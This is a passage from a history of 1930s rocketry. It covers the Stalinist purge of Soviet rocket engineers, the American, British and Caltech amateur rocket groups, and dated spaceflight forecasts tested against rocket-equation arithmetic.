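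The NKVD arrested Korolev on 27 June 1938 and accused him of sabotage on behalf of Trotsky's followers. Harrison cites one source that mentions a charge of "criminal lack of results". On 27 September a military court sentenced him to ten years. He spent months at a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east, where hunger and scurvy nearly killed him. In 1940 the authorities reduced his sentence to eight years and transferred him to a prison design office under the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, also a prisoner. Korolev and Glushko were released in the summer of 1944.

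RussianSpaceWeb suggests that the quarrel of 1934 saved Korolev's life, since the man who replaced him as deputy died. This is plausible, because the police shot both of the institute's leaders but imprisoned the engineers below them. It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a list dated 25 September 1938 and signed by Stalin and three colleagues still marked Korolev for death. Two days later the court gave him a prison term instead, for reasons nobody has explained.

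### Who was responsible

Survivors mostly blamed Andrei Kostikov, who headed the department where Dushkin worked. According to Military Review, he wrote to the institute's Party committee around mid-March 1937, two months before Tukhachevsky's arrest. In six typed pages, he accused Kleimenov, Langemak and Glushko of taking the wrong path in engine design. He admitted he could not "point to people and cite facts" that would prove sabotage, but said he had seen suspicious signs. He became acting chief engineer after Langemak's arrest and later ran the institute.

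Proza.ru's *Andrei Kostikov, Sergei Korolev and Russial encycl* (2021) records that Korolev and Glushko wrote to the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* in January 1957, accusing Kostikov of working to have the institute's leaders arrested and of profiting from the arrests. They were in a good position to know, but they had also lost six years of their lives and had good reason to hate him.

Colleagues clearly made written accusations, but it is much harder to show that these caused the arrests. More than seven months passed between Kostikov's letter and Kleimenov's arrest. In that time Stalin purged the institute's patron, which in 1937 was enough to put its director in danger. That same autumn the NKVD arrested Tupolev and many of his staff, who had no connection to Kostikov. RussianSpaceWeb says only that, according to Russian historians, Kostikov "might have" inspired the arrests at the institute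 to advance his career.

The link is stronger in Glushko's case. His colleagues condemned his work a month before his arrest, and their report gave the police a technical basis for a charge of sabotage. But the claim that he would have stayed free without the report is an inference.

The arrests did not simply settle the technical dispute either. In his letter, Kostikov had asked for less work on powder rockets and acid engines and more on oxygen engines, but after the arrests the institute concentrated on powder rockets, and Dushkin, an oxygen specialist, switched to nitric acid. The purge removed the powder expert Langemak as well as the liquid-fuel specialists. Harrison concludes that the NKVD showed little bias between people doing different kinds of work. Kostikov's position did not protect him for long, and the police arrested him too in 1944, after his promised rocket interceptor failed.

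Soviet censorship kept the purge of the rocket engineers out of print for decades. Official histories presented Kostikov as the father of the powder rockets that Langemak had helped design, and historians could not publish a different account until the late 1980s. *Book notes, October 1969* (1969), in the underground human rights bulletin *A Chronicle of Current Events*, criticised a new biography of Korolev for leaving out his arrest. The bulletin also listed Tikhomirov among Stalin's victims, although he had died in 1930. The Soviet state cleared Kleimenov's name in 1955 and gave him and Langemak its highest civilian honour in 1991.

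### What stopped and what continued

Work on powder rockets hardly paused during the purge, because by 1937 the difficult work on the propellant was over and the army wanted the weapon. Soviet fighters fired RS-82 rockets at Japanese aircraft in the summer of 1939 and reportedly brought down two in the first encounter. During 1939 and 1940 the institute mounted a larger rocket on a truck that could fire a whole salvo, the BM-13, which soldiers called the Katyusha. It went into action on 14 July 1941 against a railway junction at Orsha. According to post-Soviet memoirs, industry supplied the army with 12 million rockets of this family during the war.

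The rockets were not accurate, so the institute also developed a version to carry poison gas, which does not need a precise hit. But the ordinary version was one of the most effective Soviet weapons when fired in large numbers.

The purge did much more damage to work on liquid-fuelled aircraft and missiles. Korolev's main project was the RP-318, a glider with one of Glushko's engines. He hoped that a later version would carry two people in pressure suits to 25 kilometres. His team ran 20 engine tests between 25 December 1937 and 5 February 1938. He approved the next trials on 26 May, a month before he was imprisoned.

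It is unclear whether his arrest ended the work. Harrison writes that officials suspended it a few days before the arrest, to save money for projects of more immediate military use. RussianSpaceWeb dates the order to store the glider to 14 July, more than two weeks after the arrest. If Harrison is right, the project had already lost support for budgetary reasons, although in 1938 losing official favour could also lead to prison.

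In December 1938 other engineers took over the glider and replaced Glushko's engine with one of Dushkin's. Vladimir Fedorov first flew it under rocket power on 28 February 1940. Glushko later said the change was unnecessary because his engine had passed its tests and used propellant more efficiently. By his figures, his engine had an exhaust velocity of 2.1 kilometres per second and Dushkin's had 1.9. But Dushkin used both propellants for cooling and started the engine on a small flow before opening the valves fully. Other designers, including Glushko, later adopted both ideas.

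Korolev's winged missile, the 212, flew twice in 1939 with Glushko's engine while both men were prisoners. Both times it took off properly but then went off course, and the institute abandoned it. Nobody can know whether Korolev would have fixed the fault, but his earlier winged missiles had failed in the same way.

### Would liquid-fuel work have moved faster?

Harrison thinks that without the arrests and other official obstacles, the Soviet lag behind Germany in rocket aircraft would have been much shorter, but that Soviet engineers probably still would not have built long-range missiles.

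In his first judgement, he says the Germans flew their first rocket aircraft, the Heinkel He 176, in 1937, but most histories give June 1939. If they are right, a glider ready in the summer of 1938 might have flown before the German machine. But the glider may not have been ready. It used the same type of engine as the 212, and on 29 May, three days after Korolev approved the trials, a test of the 212 ended in an explosion that injured him. The purge can have delayed the glider by at most about 20 months.

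Those months probably made little difference to the war. The flight of 1940 led to an order for rocket aircraft, and the BI-1, a small interceptor with a Dushkin engine, first flew on 15 May 1942. In March 1943 one dived into the ground at high speed, killing its pilot, Grigory Bakhchivandzhi. Wind tunnel tests later showed that straight wings like the BI-1's pushed the nose down near the speed of sound. Even with an earlier start, its designers would not have learned this without the wind tunnel.

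The case against an early Soviet long-range missile is stronger. In December 1937, only a few weeks after Kleimenov and Langemak were arrested, the German army tried to fly the A-3, a rocket with a thrust of 1,500 kilograms. The strongest Soviet liquid-fuelled engines then produced about 300. The Germans had opened this gap before the arrests, by concentrating on a single large weapon while the RNII spread its effort over barrage rockets, winged missiles, gliders and high-altitude rockets.

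A writer for War on the Rocks, a defence website, gives the purge more weight. He says the Soviet Union was a front-runner in rocketry until Stalin decimated the leadership of its laboratories, and he credits captured German specialists with the later recovery. His account fits powder rockets better than liquid-fuelled ones.

Harrison also considers whether the Soviet Union fell behind Germany in rocketry because it was too poor. Its output per person was about two-fifths of Germany's, and it could save money by letting richer countries try out new technologies first. But he points out that Britain had a higher income per person than Germany, the United States had a much larger economy, and both were also behind in rocketry. The same comparison counts against the purge as the main cause, since neither country had imprisoned its rocket engineers.

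## Rocket groups in the United States and Britain

Neither Britain nor the United States had a large state rocket programme in the 1930s. Science-fiction readers founded the main rocket societies, in New York in 1930 and Liverpool in 1933. In 1936 a few students and two people from outside the university began testing engines at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). All three groups had very little money.

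### The American Interplanetary Society

Eleven men and one woman founded the American Interplanetary Society on 4 April 1930 in the New York apartment of Edward Pendray, a newspaper reporter. According to Winter's *Prelude to the Space Age* (1983), nine of the twelve either wrote science fiction or worked for Hugo Gernsback, who published the magazine *Science Wonder Stories*. The first president, David Lasser, was the magazine's managing editor until 1933, when Gernsback fired him for his socialism, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Lasser, David*.

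Pendray recalled that the founders thought a few public meetings and newspaper announcements would bring in money and engineers. They were good at publicity. In January 1931 about 2,000 people came to the American Museum of Natural History to see Fritz Lang's spaceflight film and hear Robert Esnault-Pelterie. Esnault-Pelterie had a cold, so Pendray gave the talk. That year Lasser, Pendray and a third member paid about $12,000 to publish Lasser's *The Conquest of Space*, the first book in English on the subject.

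The society had enthusiasts but no engine design, and Goddard declined to help. Pendray and his wife, the journalist Leatrice Gregory, paid their own way to Berlin in April 1931 to visit the VfR's rocket field. Pendray and Willy Ley knew so little of each other's language that they could discuss engines only through drawings. The couple watched a small liquid-fuelled motor fire, the first either had seen, and came home wanting to build one.

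*Celestial Visions* (Hajramezan 2021) argues that American rocketry grew out of science fiction. The society's members did come from science fiction, but the design of its first rocket came from Berlin. Like the VfR's Repulsors, it had two parallel tubes for tanks, and its engine was water-cooled. Hugh Pierce, who sold subway tickets, built it in a basement. Companies donated the liquid oxygen and the engine castings, a cocktail shaker served as the water jacket, and a saucepan held the parachute. The rocket and its test stand cost $49.40.

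On 12 November 1932 the members fired the rocket on its stand at a farm near Stockton, New Jersey. It produced 60 pounds (27 kilograms) of thrust, about four times its loaded weight, for 20 to 30 seconds. Leftover gasoline then caught fire, and the members decided the rocket was unfit to fly.

Bernard Smith, an unemployed handyman, rebuilt it without the water jacket or parachute. On 14 May 1933 this second rocket rose about 250 feet (76 metres) from a beach on Staten Island before its oxygen tank burst. The third never flew because its oxygen tank surrounded the gasoline tank, and the oxygen boiled away as fast as the members poured it in.

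John Shesta, a civil engineer, designed the fourth rocket, which had one combustion chamber with four nozzles. On 9 September 1934 it reached 382 feet (116 metres) and came down 1,338 feet away. The society calculated a top speed of more than 1,000 feet (305 metres) per second, but this is almost certainly too high. The whole flight path was only 1,585 feet long, so the rocket would have had to accelerate at nearly ten times gravity all the way to the ground.

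### From flights to static tests

The society made no more flights with liquid fuel. At its annual meeting in April 1934, it had $15.37, and the members renamed it the American Rocket Society because they thought the word "interplanetary" put people off, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission also reports. They said they had not given up the goal of space travel, but from then on they wrote little about it.

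In 1935 Shesta built a stand that held an engine with its nozzle pointing upward. A film camera recorded gauges for thrust, fuel pressure and chamber pressure, so members could plot curves of thrust against time, which the VfR had lacked in 1932.

The first results were poor. On 21 April 1935 the members fired five motors in a field next to Pendray's house, and none withstood the heat. In June they recorded thrusts of 54 to 128 pounds (24 to 58 kilograms) in runs that averaged eight seconds. In October a motor exploded, and a fragment broke a bystander's elbow. The members collected money from the spectators for her hospital bill, and their journal did not mention the accident.

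Winter considers these tests far more significant than the flights, and the evidence supports him. The tests showed which motors failed and how soon, while the two flights lasted seconds and gave no measurements of the engines. James Wyld, who saw the October explosion, developed his fuel-cooled motor in this programme. Aeronautical engineers also became interested, and Alexander Klemin, who taught at New York University, joined the society.

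### The British Interplanetary Society and the law

Phillip Cleator, a 23-year-old engineer from Wallasey, near Liverpool, learned of the American society from one of Gernsback's magazines. In September 1933 he appealed for members in a Liverpool newspaper and got almost no response. A front-page story in the *Daily Express* drew more replies, and he founded the British Interplanetary Society on 13 October.

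Cleator wanted to experiment, but the Explosives Act of 1875 barred private people from making gunpowder, other explosives or rockets. The Act predated liquid-fuelled engines, but officials applied it to those as well. In 1936 they stopped a London member, Ralph Morris, from building a liquid-fuelled rocket. Cleator approached two members of Parliament, who did not help.

Eric Burgess, a schoolboy who had founded a separate society in Manchester, tried anyway. On 27 March 1937, about 100 people watched his group light six powder rockets. Five barely left the ground, and the sixth exploded and injured some spectators. The police summoned Burgess and three friends to court, where a barrister defended them for free. The magistrate let them off after they promised never to use potassium chlorate and sulphur again.

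Officials did not enforce the law consistently. In 1934 the German Gerhard Zucker fired mail rockets in Sussex in front of reporters. The inventor Harry Grindell-Matthews tested rockets on his estate in Wales, apparently under a government contract. The society had no such contract, and the Air Ministry told Cleator in 1934 that it would not be "justified in spending any time or money" on jet propulsion.

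Even without the Act, the society could hardly have built much, because its research fund held £5. The first American rocket had cost at least twice that, even though most of its materials were free. Members used the fund to test between 80 and 120 possible fuels, burning only a pinch of each.

### The lunar ship

The society moved to London in 1937 and decided to design a voyage to the Moon on paper. Air & Space Magazine's *H.M.S. Moon Rocket* calls the result the first systematic analysis of such a trip. About a dozen members took part, led by Jack Edwards, the director of a small electronics firm. Arthur C. Clarke, later a famous science-fiction writer, handled the astronomy. The group published the design in January 1939.

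The ship was 32 metres tall and 6 metres wide, with six stages. Each stage was a honeycomb of solid-fuel motors, about 2,500 in all. Small motors would be cheap to mass-produce, and the crew could light as many as they needed, which gave some control over the thrust. The first five stages would take the ship to the Moon and land it, and the sixth would lift it off again. Winter gives these masses, converted here to tonnes:

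| Part | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Propellant | 1,043 |
| Structure | 249 |
| Food, water, air, batteries and tools | 4.5 |
| Cabin for two or three people | 0.7 |
| Sum of the parts | 1,297 |
| Stated total | 900 |

The stated propellant weight is greater than the stated total. Air & Space Magazine gives a total of 1,000 tons, so the propellant figure is probably wrong.

The design's worst error does not depend on which total is right. Leaving the Earth takes a delta-v of about 12.7 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air. Landing on the Moon and taking off again take about 2.5 each. The crew planned to brake in the Earth's atmosphere and land by parachute, so the whole trip takes about 17.7.

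The highest exhaust velocity anyone had measured from powder was 2.4 kilometres per second, which Goddard reached in heavy steel chambers. In the British design, about a fifth of each stage was structure. Even if the ship dropped each motor's casing the moment it burned out, this dead weight would cut the effective exhaust velocity to about 1.9 kilometres per second. The rocket equation then requires a mass ratio of roughly 9,000, so a 1,000-tonne ship would return weighing about 110 kilograms. Bringing back even the empty cabin would take an exhaust velocity of about 3 kilometres per second, which only the best modern solid motors approach, and only in a vacuum.

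The committee hoped to close this gap with chemistry. Arthur Janser, a chemist from Vienna, and Edwards favoured solid mixtures with powdered metal added, which release more heat. This was a good idea, and modern solid motors contain powdered aluminium. Janser and Edwards planned to test their mixtures in real motors once the society could pay for it, but it never had the money.

Landing the whole ship on the Moon was another inefficient choice, because it meant carrying the propellant for the trip home down to the surface and back up. In 1949, according to Darling's *Ross, H(arry) E*, committee member Harry Ross proposed leaving that propellant in orbit around the Moon, as the Apollo missions later did.

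The ship was to spin so that the crew would feel some weight. Winter gives a rate of three turns a second, at which a person at the outer wall would feel more than 100 times their normal weight. Air & Space Magazine gives one turn every three and a half seconds, which would produce almost exactly normal weight there and must be the intended rate. Even at that rate, the crew would have felt dizzy whenever they turned their heads.

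The ship's spin would make the stars appear to whirl past the windows, so R. A. Smith, who drew up much of the ship, designed a viewer called the coelostat. Two mirrors turned to cancel the spin and sent a steady image to two fixed mirrors. The society built a working model and showed it at the Science Museum in London in March 1939. It was the only major instrument for the ship that the members finished.

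The designers were right about several things, including the return through the atmosphere and the collection of rocks. They badly underestimated the cost at £200,000, which would have allowed only about £80 for each motor even if everything else were free. The society closed soon after war broke out. Clarke sent copies of its last journals to the American Rocket Society so that the work would survive.

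### The Caltech group

In 1935 William Bollay, a graduate assistant at Caltech, lectured on rocket aircraft, and newspapers reported the lecture. The reports attracted John Parsons, a self-taught chemist, and Edward Forman, a mechanic, who wanted help building a liquid-fuelled engine. Bollay's colleagues sent them to Frank Malina, a graduate student. Malina took the idea to Theodore von Kármán, who ran the aeronautics laboratory. Von Kármán let the two outsiders work there but could offer no money.

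Malina and his friends read the pioneers' work and concluded that nobody yet knew enough to design an engine that would deliver a given performance. They decided not to build a rocket until they had an engine good enough to use in one. Malina recalled in *The Rocket Pioneers*, his memoir of the group, that Parsons and Forman found this plan too austere and could not resist firing a few powder models.

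The group combined theory and testing. It would calculate what happened to the gas in an engine and how high a rocket with a given exhaust velocity and mass ratio would climb, then use static tests to find out what real engines could do. For example, without air resistance, a rocket with an exhaust velocity of 1.75 kilometres per second, a mass ratio of 2 and a thrust three times its starting weight would reach about 55 kilometres. Balloons could reach only about 32 kilometres, so even a modest engine might take a rocket higher if air resistance did not reduce its height too much.

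The first engine burned methyl alcohol in oxygen gas. The gas cylinders were too heavy to fly, but they let the group avoid handling liquid oxygen. During the last attempt on 31 October 1936, in a dry riverbed outside Pasadena, an oxygen hose caught fire and whipped around on the ground while everyone ran. On 16 January 1937 the engine ran for 44 seconds at a chamber pressure of 75 pounds per square inch, or about 5 atmospheres.

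That was a long run for an uncooled engine, probably because the pressure was low and thinner gas heats the walls more slowly. The low pressure also limited the exhaust velocity to about 1.75 kilometres per second.

In March 1937 Malina and another student, Apollo Smith, finished their analysis of how high a rocket could climb. The results persuaded von Kármán to let the group test small engines on campus. Weld Arnold, an assistant in the astrophysics laboratory, then offered $1,000 if he could join as photographer. His money paid for the early research, according to Engineering and Science's *Research and Development at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, GALCIT* (1946).

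The group, which people on campus called the "suicide squad", measured thrust by hanging an engine from a 50-foot (15-metre) pendulum inside the laboratory building. The farther the engine pushed itself sideways, the greater the thrust. An engine whose thrust was a twentieth of the hanging weight would move about 76 centimetres. But a misfire filled the building with nitrogen dioxide and alcohol, which rusted much of the equipment, and the laboratory threw the group out. They moved outdoors, where their apparatus exploded in about 1939. A piece of a gauge flew through the spot where Malina usually sat, but he was away delivering a typewriter.

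### Money for take-offs

In August 1938 an aircraft company in San Diego asked Caltech whether rockets could help heavily loaded flying boats take off. Malina wrote a report saying they could. An army ordnance officer visited in October and told the group that rockets had little military use. But the Army Air Corps had the same problem, and its commander, General Henry Arnold, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice.

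Malina presented a report to the Academy's committee on 28 December 1938. Soon afterwards it gave the group $1,000 to study assisted take-off and propose a research programme. The group became the Air Corps Jet Propulsion Research Project in 1939. Malina and von Kármán used the word "jet" because scientists still considered "rocket" disreputable.

Assisted take-off avoided most of the problems that had defeated the rocket builders. The engine only has to run for a few seconds, the pilot steers, and the wings carry the weight. Adding 1,000 pounds (454 kilograms) of thrust for 20 seconds takes only about 50 kilograms of propellant, even with the slow exhaust of the Caltech engine. The Air Corps could therefore use an engine that was nowhere near good enough for space.

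### What each group lacked

Shortage of money held back all three groups, but the British also lacked permission to test engines. Although they had capable engineers, they produced only a viewer and a set of drawings. The American Rocket Society could test, although the police sometimes threatened to stop it. By the end of 1938 it had a better engine than Caltech's, Wyld's self-cooling motor, which had an exhaust velocity of about 2.1 kilometres per second.

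The Caltech group had von Kármán, whose standing brought it before the Academy's committee. Being at a university was not enough alone. Four Yale students and a machinist founded the Yale Rocket Club in 1935. A few professors gave advice and classrooms, but the club had almost no money and never fired the motors it built.

The Cleveland Rocket Society, founded in 1933, had a trained engineer, Ernst Loebell, and a test field on a rich member's family estate. It fired several engines but recorded almost no data. By 1935 Loebell had built large engines cooled by their own propellants, but the society ran out of money before it could test them.

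The American Rocket Society had no patron like von Kármán, and Pendray failed twice to raise a research fund. In 1934 he asked for $100,000, and Klemin told him the plan was too vague about which experiments it would pay for. Wyld and his partners got government money only after the United States entered the war, when the navy gave their company a contract for rockets to help aircraft take off.

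## What the pioneers and their critics predicted

The people who worked out the theory of spaceflight rarely said when it would happen. Most dated forecasts came from journalists or from people seeking publicity or money, and all those in the table below failed.

| Who | When | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsiolkovsky | 1903 | Exploring space by rocket | "Far distant" future | First satellite in 1957 |
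| Oberth | 1923 | Space machines might pay | "Within a few decades", if conditions allowed | Communications satellites earned money from the 1960s |
| Yakov Perelman, Soviet science writer | April 1924 | Goddard's rocket hits the Moon | 4 July 1924 | Goddard had no such rocket; a Soviet probe hit the Moon in 1959 |
| *Nauka i tekhnika*, Soviet magazine | May 1926 | Goddard's rocket carries passengers to the Moon | 1926 | His first liquid-fuelled rocket had just risen 41 feet |
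| Alexander Bickerton, New Zealand professor | 1926 | A projectile escapes the Earth | Never | A Soviet probe escaped in January 1959 |
| Alexander Fedorov, Soviet inventor | May 1927 | He flies to the Moon | September 1927 | He showed a wooden model |
| Esnault-Pelterie | January 1928 | People fly to the Moon | No date | Apollo astronauts landed in 1969 |
| Oberth | 1929 | A rocket flies for Fritz Lang's film premiere | 15 October 1929 | It never left the ground |
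| Oberth | 1929 | Rockets carry mail across the Atlantic | No date | Nobody started such a service |
| Lyon, self-described physicist | December 1930 | A rocket rises 70 to 90 miles | At once | He had probably built nothing |
| Pendray | 1932 | His society's first rocket rises several miles | First flight | Rebuilt, it rose 250 feet in 1933 |
| Nebel | 1932 | A rocket rises 3.5 kilometres | 22 June 1932 | It rose 600 metres at most |
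| Richard Woolley, British astronomer | 1936 | Interplanetary travel is unpractical "under present conditions" | No date | Nobody has yet visited another planet, but people have landed on the Moon |

### Pioneers who would not name a year

Tsiolkovsky seems to have grown more cautious once he had done the calculations. In 1883 he ended a manuscript called "Free Space" by declaring that humanity could conquer space in the near future. The exact wording is uncertain because Mikhail Marov, the editor of Tsiolkovsky's selected works, paraphrases the sentence rather than quoting it. By 1903 Tsiolkovsky placed the promise of rockets in "the far distant nebulous future" and warned that his study did not settle whether anyone could build one. In a 1911 letter he wrote that people would first venture timidly beyond the atmosphere and then conquer all the space around the Sun, but he gave no dates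 for either step.

Oberth came closer to giving a date. Three of the four claims that open *The Rocket into Planetary Space* (1923) concern what machines could do, and he attached no time to them. The fourth is that building the machines may become profitable under certain economic conditions, which "might arise within a few decades".

All four of Oberth's claims eventually came true. A V-2 rose above 100 kilometres in 1944, satellites and Moon probes followed from 1957, Yuri Gagarin flew in 1961, and communications satellites were earning money about four decades after the book. His first claim was too optimistic about timing. He thought the technology of 1923 was already good enough to build a rocket that could leave the atmosphere, but engineers then spent about twenty years learning to cool the engine, feed it propellant and steer the rocket.

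By 1929 Oberth was proposing a nearer goal. *Rocketeering*, a New Zealand newspaper article from that November, reports that he hoped "ultimately" to send mail by rocket between Europe and America, and that journeys to the Moon, Mars or Venus came second. The article draws on an editorial in the *Christian Science Monitor*.

The mail rocket was not much easier to build than a satellite launcher, though it sounded more practical. To throw a load 6,000 kilometres, far enough to deliver mail to New York, a rocket has to give it a speed of at least 6.2 kilometres per second, nearly four-fifths of orbital speed.

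Other pioneers also avoided dates. Esnault-Pelterie told readers in 1928 that people would certainly fly to the Moon, and he estimated how long the journey would take but not when it would happen. Max Valier argued for an order of steps, starting with fitting rockets to existing vehicles.

David Lasser's *The Conquest of Space* (1931) also expressed hopes without giving dates. According to Winter, no publisher was interested, so Lasser and two friends printed about 5,000 copies themselves to educate the public.

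### The Moon rocket of 4 July 1924

The period's best-known forecast of when a rocket would reach the Moon was a rumour about Goddard. On 29 December 1923, after one of his talks, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Rocket From Earth to Moon is Almost Accomplished Fact". Goddard had not yet flown any liquid-fuelled rocket.

Soviet readers had already heard of Goddard. The October 1923 *Izvestiia* notice that upset Tsiolkovsky also mentioned Goddard's "sensational plan" to send a rocket to the Moon. Fridrikh Tsander gave more details in a public talk in January 1924.

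Mikhail Lapirov-Skoblo then wrote in *Pravda* on 15 April that Goddard intended to fire his rocket "next year". His readers had good reason to trust him. Siddiqi describes him as an influential member of the new Soviet technical elite. Lenin had personally chosen him for the commission that planned Russia's electrification, and he headed *Pravda*'s science department.

Six days later Perelman wrote in an evening newspaper that the first gigantic rocket would fly to the Moon on 4 July 1924 and explode there with a flash that powerful telescopes could see. Future historians, he wrote, would remember the year as a great stage in the evolution of technology. "Victory is ensured", he added. Perelman, usually a careful writer, later traced the date to a note in the March issue of *Popular Science* and an article in the British newspaper the *Observer*.

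In May the president of an astronomy society in Leningrad telegraphed Goddard to ask, "Is it true you send 4 July racket to Moon". Perelman also sent a telegram, and Goddard replied that money was the only obstacle. A careful reader could have inferred that no launch was near, but the reply also implied that everything but the money was ready.

On 13 June *Izvestiia*'s science reporter, citing the *New York Herald*, wrote that Goddard had postponed the launch to August. August also passed without a launch. The Society for the Study of Interplanetary Communications advertised V. V. Sharonov's October lectures with posters at major Moscow intersections, headlined "Flight to Other Worlds".

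Sharonov's main talk on 1 October was billed as the truth about the launch of Goddard's projectile "on 4 August 1924". Mounted police had to hold back the crowd, which had come to hear about a launch whose announced date had already passed. The talk was repeated on 4 October, 33 years to the day before the launch of Sputnik, and a public debate followed.

The rumour lasted because Goddard had in fact proposed such a rocket, though only on paper. Few Soviet writers could have checked this, because Nikolai Rynin, who may have been the first person in the country to own a copy of the monograph, did not receive his until February 1926.

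Similar stories kept appearing. In May 1926 the magazine *Nauka i tekhnika* reported that Goddard had finished a rocket that would carry passengers to the Moon that year, and that 52 people had volunteered. Less than three months later, after readers asked whether this was true, the magazine correctly explained that he was studying the upper atmosphere and had only speculated about the Moon. Amateur astronomers in Moscow prepared questions for him because they believed he was coming to debate his Moon shot. In 1929 a physics professor in Ekaterinburg and two of his students asked to be passengers on a flight they expected in July.

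### Promises from builders and promoters

Alexander Fedorov, an organiser of the 1927 Moscow exhibition, promised to fly to the Moon that September. He was not the pamphleteer of the same name whose work had prompted Tsiolkovsky's calculations. He claimed that his machine was half built and showed a reporter a letter from Goddard. The letter probably contained little more than good wishes, since Goddard had wished the exhibition luck and then declined to continue the correspondence.

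Lyon's claims were probably fraudulent. In a dispatch from Vienna in December 1930, he claimed to have finished a two-stage liquid-fuelled rocket weighing 132 pounds. He said he would soon fire it to a height of 70 to 90 miles from a mountain in the Italian Alps. In February newspapers reported that it had exploded and injured him and several mechanics. In July he announced that he would launch two birds and two mice from Tripoli, and in September he claimed that animals had already gone up more than a mile. According to Winter, Pendray wrote to him repeatedly without getting an answer and came to suspect that he had built no rockets and had taken his data from published work.

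Lyon's claim was physically possible, so no one could have disproved it with the rocket equation. Only a witness or a measurement could have shown whether the rocket existed. Reaching 90 miles takes about 1.7 kilometres per second, or roughly 2 with losses to gravity and air. At an exhaust velocity of 1.5 kilometres per second, each of two stages would need a mass ratio of only about 1.95.

In 1932 Pendray hoped that his society's first rocket might rise several miles and set an altitude record for liquid fuel. His forecast was honest and physically possible. Reaching 5 kilometres with a 25-second burn requires a delta-v of about 0.56 kilometres per second, ignoring air resistance. Even a rocket with a slow exhaust of 1 kilometre per second could achieve that with a mass ratio of 1.75. But the rebuilt rocket's oxygen tank burst two seconds after take-off in 1933.

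Rudolf Nebel's promise to the German army failed because he could not steer his rocket.

Sergei Korolev had much better grounds for his forecast of 17 September 1957. In a lecture for the centenary of Tsiolkovsky's birth, he said that the Soviet Union and the United States would attempt their first satellite launches "in the very near future". The Soviet Union had already tested the missile that would launch Sputnik 17 days later, so Korolev was describing a schedule rather than guessing how long an invention would take.

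### The critics and their arithmetic

The 1920 *New York Times* editorial was wrong about how rockets work. Later critics mostly understood the physics but made wrong assumptions about the rocket.

In 1926 Bickerton, who had taught the physicist Ernest Rutherford, dismissed the idea of shooting at the Moon. Darling reproduces his argument in *Bickerton, Alexander William (1842–1929)* but does not say where it first appeared. A projectile needs a speed of 7 miles per second to escape the Earth, and at that speed each gram has 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerin holds less than 1,500 calories per gram. Since the explosive has only a tenth of the energy needed to lift even itself, Bickerton concluded that the idea was basically impossible.

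Bickerton's figures are right, but they only show that each gram sent into space needs at least ten grams of explosive. He overlooked, as Ludwig Loos may have in 1900, that the explosive does not have to escape with the load.

If all the nitroglycerin's energy went into the motion of the gas, the exhaust velocity would be about 3.5 kilometres per second, and the rocket equation would give a mass ratio of 24 for reaching 7 miles (11.3 kilometres) per second. Each gram that escaped would then need 23 grams of explosive, holding about 34,500 calories, more than twice the energy the gram itself needs. The exhaust gas would carry off the rest.

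At 2.4 kilometres per second, the fastest exhaust Goddard had measured, a rocket would need a mass ratio of about 110, before losses to gravity and air. No single-stage rocket of the time could have reached that, but three stages with ratios below 5 each could have, because the ratios multiply. Goddard had patented staging 12 years earlier.

Woolley's *Interplanetary Travel* (1936), a review in *Nature* of Phillip Cleator's book *Rockets Through Space*, is a much stronger criticism. Woolley, who later became Astronomer Royal, also noted that no chemical fuel could lift its own mass out of the Earth's gravity. But he recognised that a rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, and he objected to the size of the rocket needed. He wrote that sending 20 tons to Venus and back would take a rocket of 20 million tons.

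This is a mass ratio of a million. Leaving the Earth for Venus takes about 13 kilometres per second, including losses, and leaving Venus takes at least another 10.7. If the ship brakes in the atmosphere at both planets, the total is 23.7 kilometres per second. He did not state an exhaust velocity, but a mass ratio of a million corresponds to one of only 1.7 kilometres per second, a fair figure for amateur engines in 1936. With an exhaust velocity of 3 kilometres per second, the mass ratio falls to about 2,700 and the rocket's mass to 54,000 tons.

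Woolley also doubted that a small party wearing gas masks could assemble a two-million-ton return rocket on Venus. At the exhaust velocity his own argument implies, the rocket would weigh about 10,000 tons, one two-hundredth of his figure but still far more than a few people could assemble.

His next objection was that a ship would have no fuel to spare for braking. This is a minor problem for a Moon landing, which requires a velocity change of about 2.5 kilometres per second. At an exhaust velocity of 3 kilometres per second, the ship needs only 2.3 times as much mass before landing as after it. He also thought that a parachute would probably burn on the return to Earth, and he was right about a light parachute at that speed. But he suggested that the heat might only pit the surface of a thick-walled rocket, which is fairly close to how a heat shield works.

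Woolley was right about Cleator's alternatives too. Cleator had proposed using atomic energy and cancelling gravity electrically. Woolley replied that even an atomic rocket would have to carry mass to expel, and that no experiment supported the idea of cancelling gravity.

Woolley then suggested a project he thought might be within the societies' reach, a rocket that would carry a spectrograph up 100 miles to photograph the Sun's ultraviolet light, which the atmosphere blocks. In October 1946 a captured V-2 launched in New Mexico took the first such photographs. Woolley had picked the right use for the first large rockets, although an army rather than a society built the one that took the photographs.

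In 1934 the British Air Ministry refused to spend money on jet propulsion for aeroplanes. Its reason, as usually quoted, was that jets showed no sign of competing with an engine and propeller. This was correct for a rocket on an aeroplane of that time. At a speed of 100 metres per second and an exhaust velocity of 2,000, only about a tenth of the jet's energy moves the aeroplane, while a good propeller puts about four-fifths of its engine's power into moving it.

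But the comparison did not apply to flight above the atmosphere, where a propeller cannot work. It soon failed for aeroplanes as well. A turbojet takes its oxygen from the air and pushes out far more gas at a lower speed than a rocket does, and the first turbojet aeroplane flew in Germany in August 1939.

Woolley mentioned Cleator's complaint about the Ministry and wrote that everyone should be thankful for its indifference, as long as other countries' ministries were just as indifferent. By March 1936 the German army had been developing liquid-fuelled rockets for more than four years.

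### Errors that recur

Optimists often got the physics right but badly misjudged the costs. Winter writes that the societies generally believed solutions to technical problems would fall into place. The British society estimated that its lunar ship would cost £200,000. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion, roughly ten thousand times as much even after allowing for inflation. Estimates for small projects could also be too high. Pendray's committee expected its first rocket to cost $1,000, about twenty times the actual cost.

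Forecasts that depended on money were hard to prove wrong. Goddard's reply to Perelman was one example. Another came in February 1932, when Pendray told an audience that a thousand members would allow his society to continue its experiments. Neither man got what he asked for at the time, so neither forecast was fairly tested. Such forecasts also obscured technical problems that nobody had yet met. In 1924, for example, money would have bought Goddard a larger workshop but not a working guidance system.

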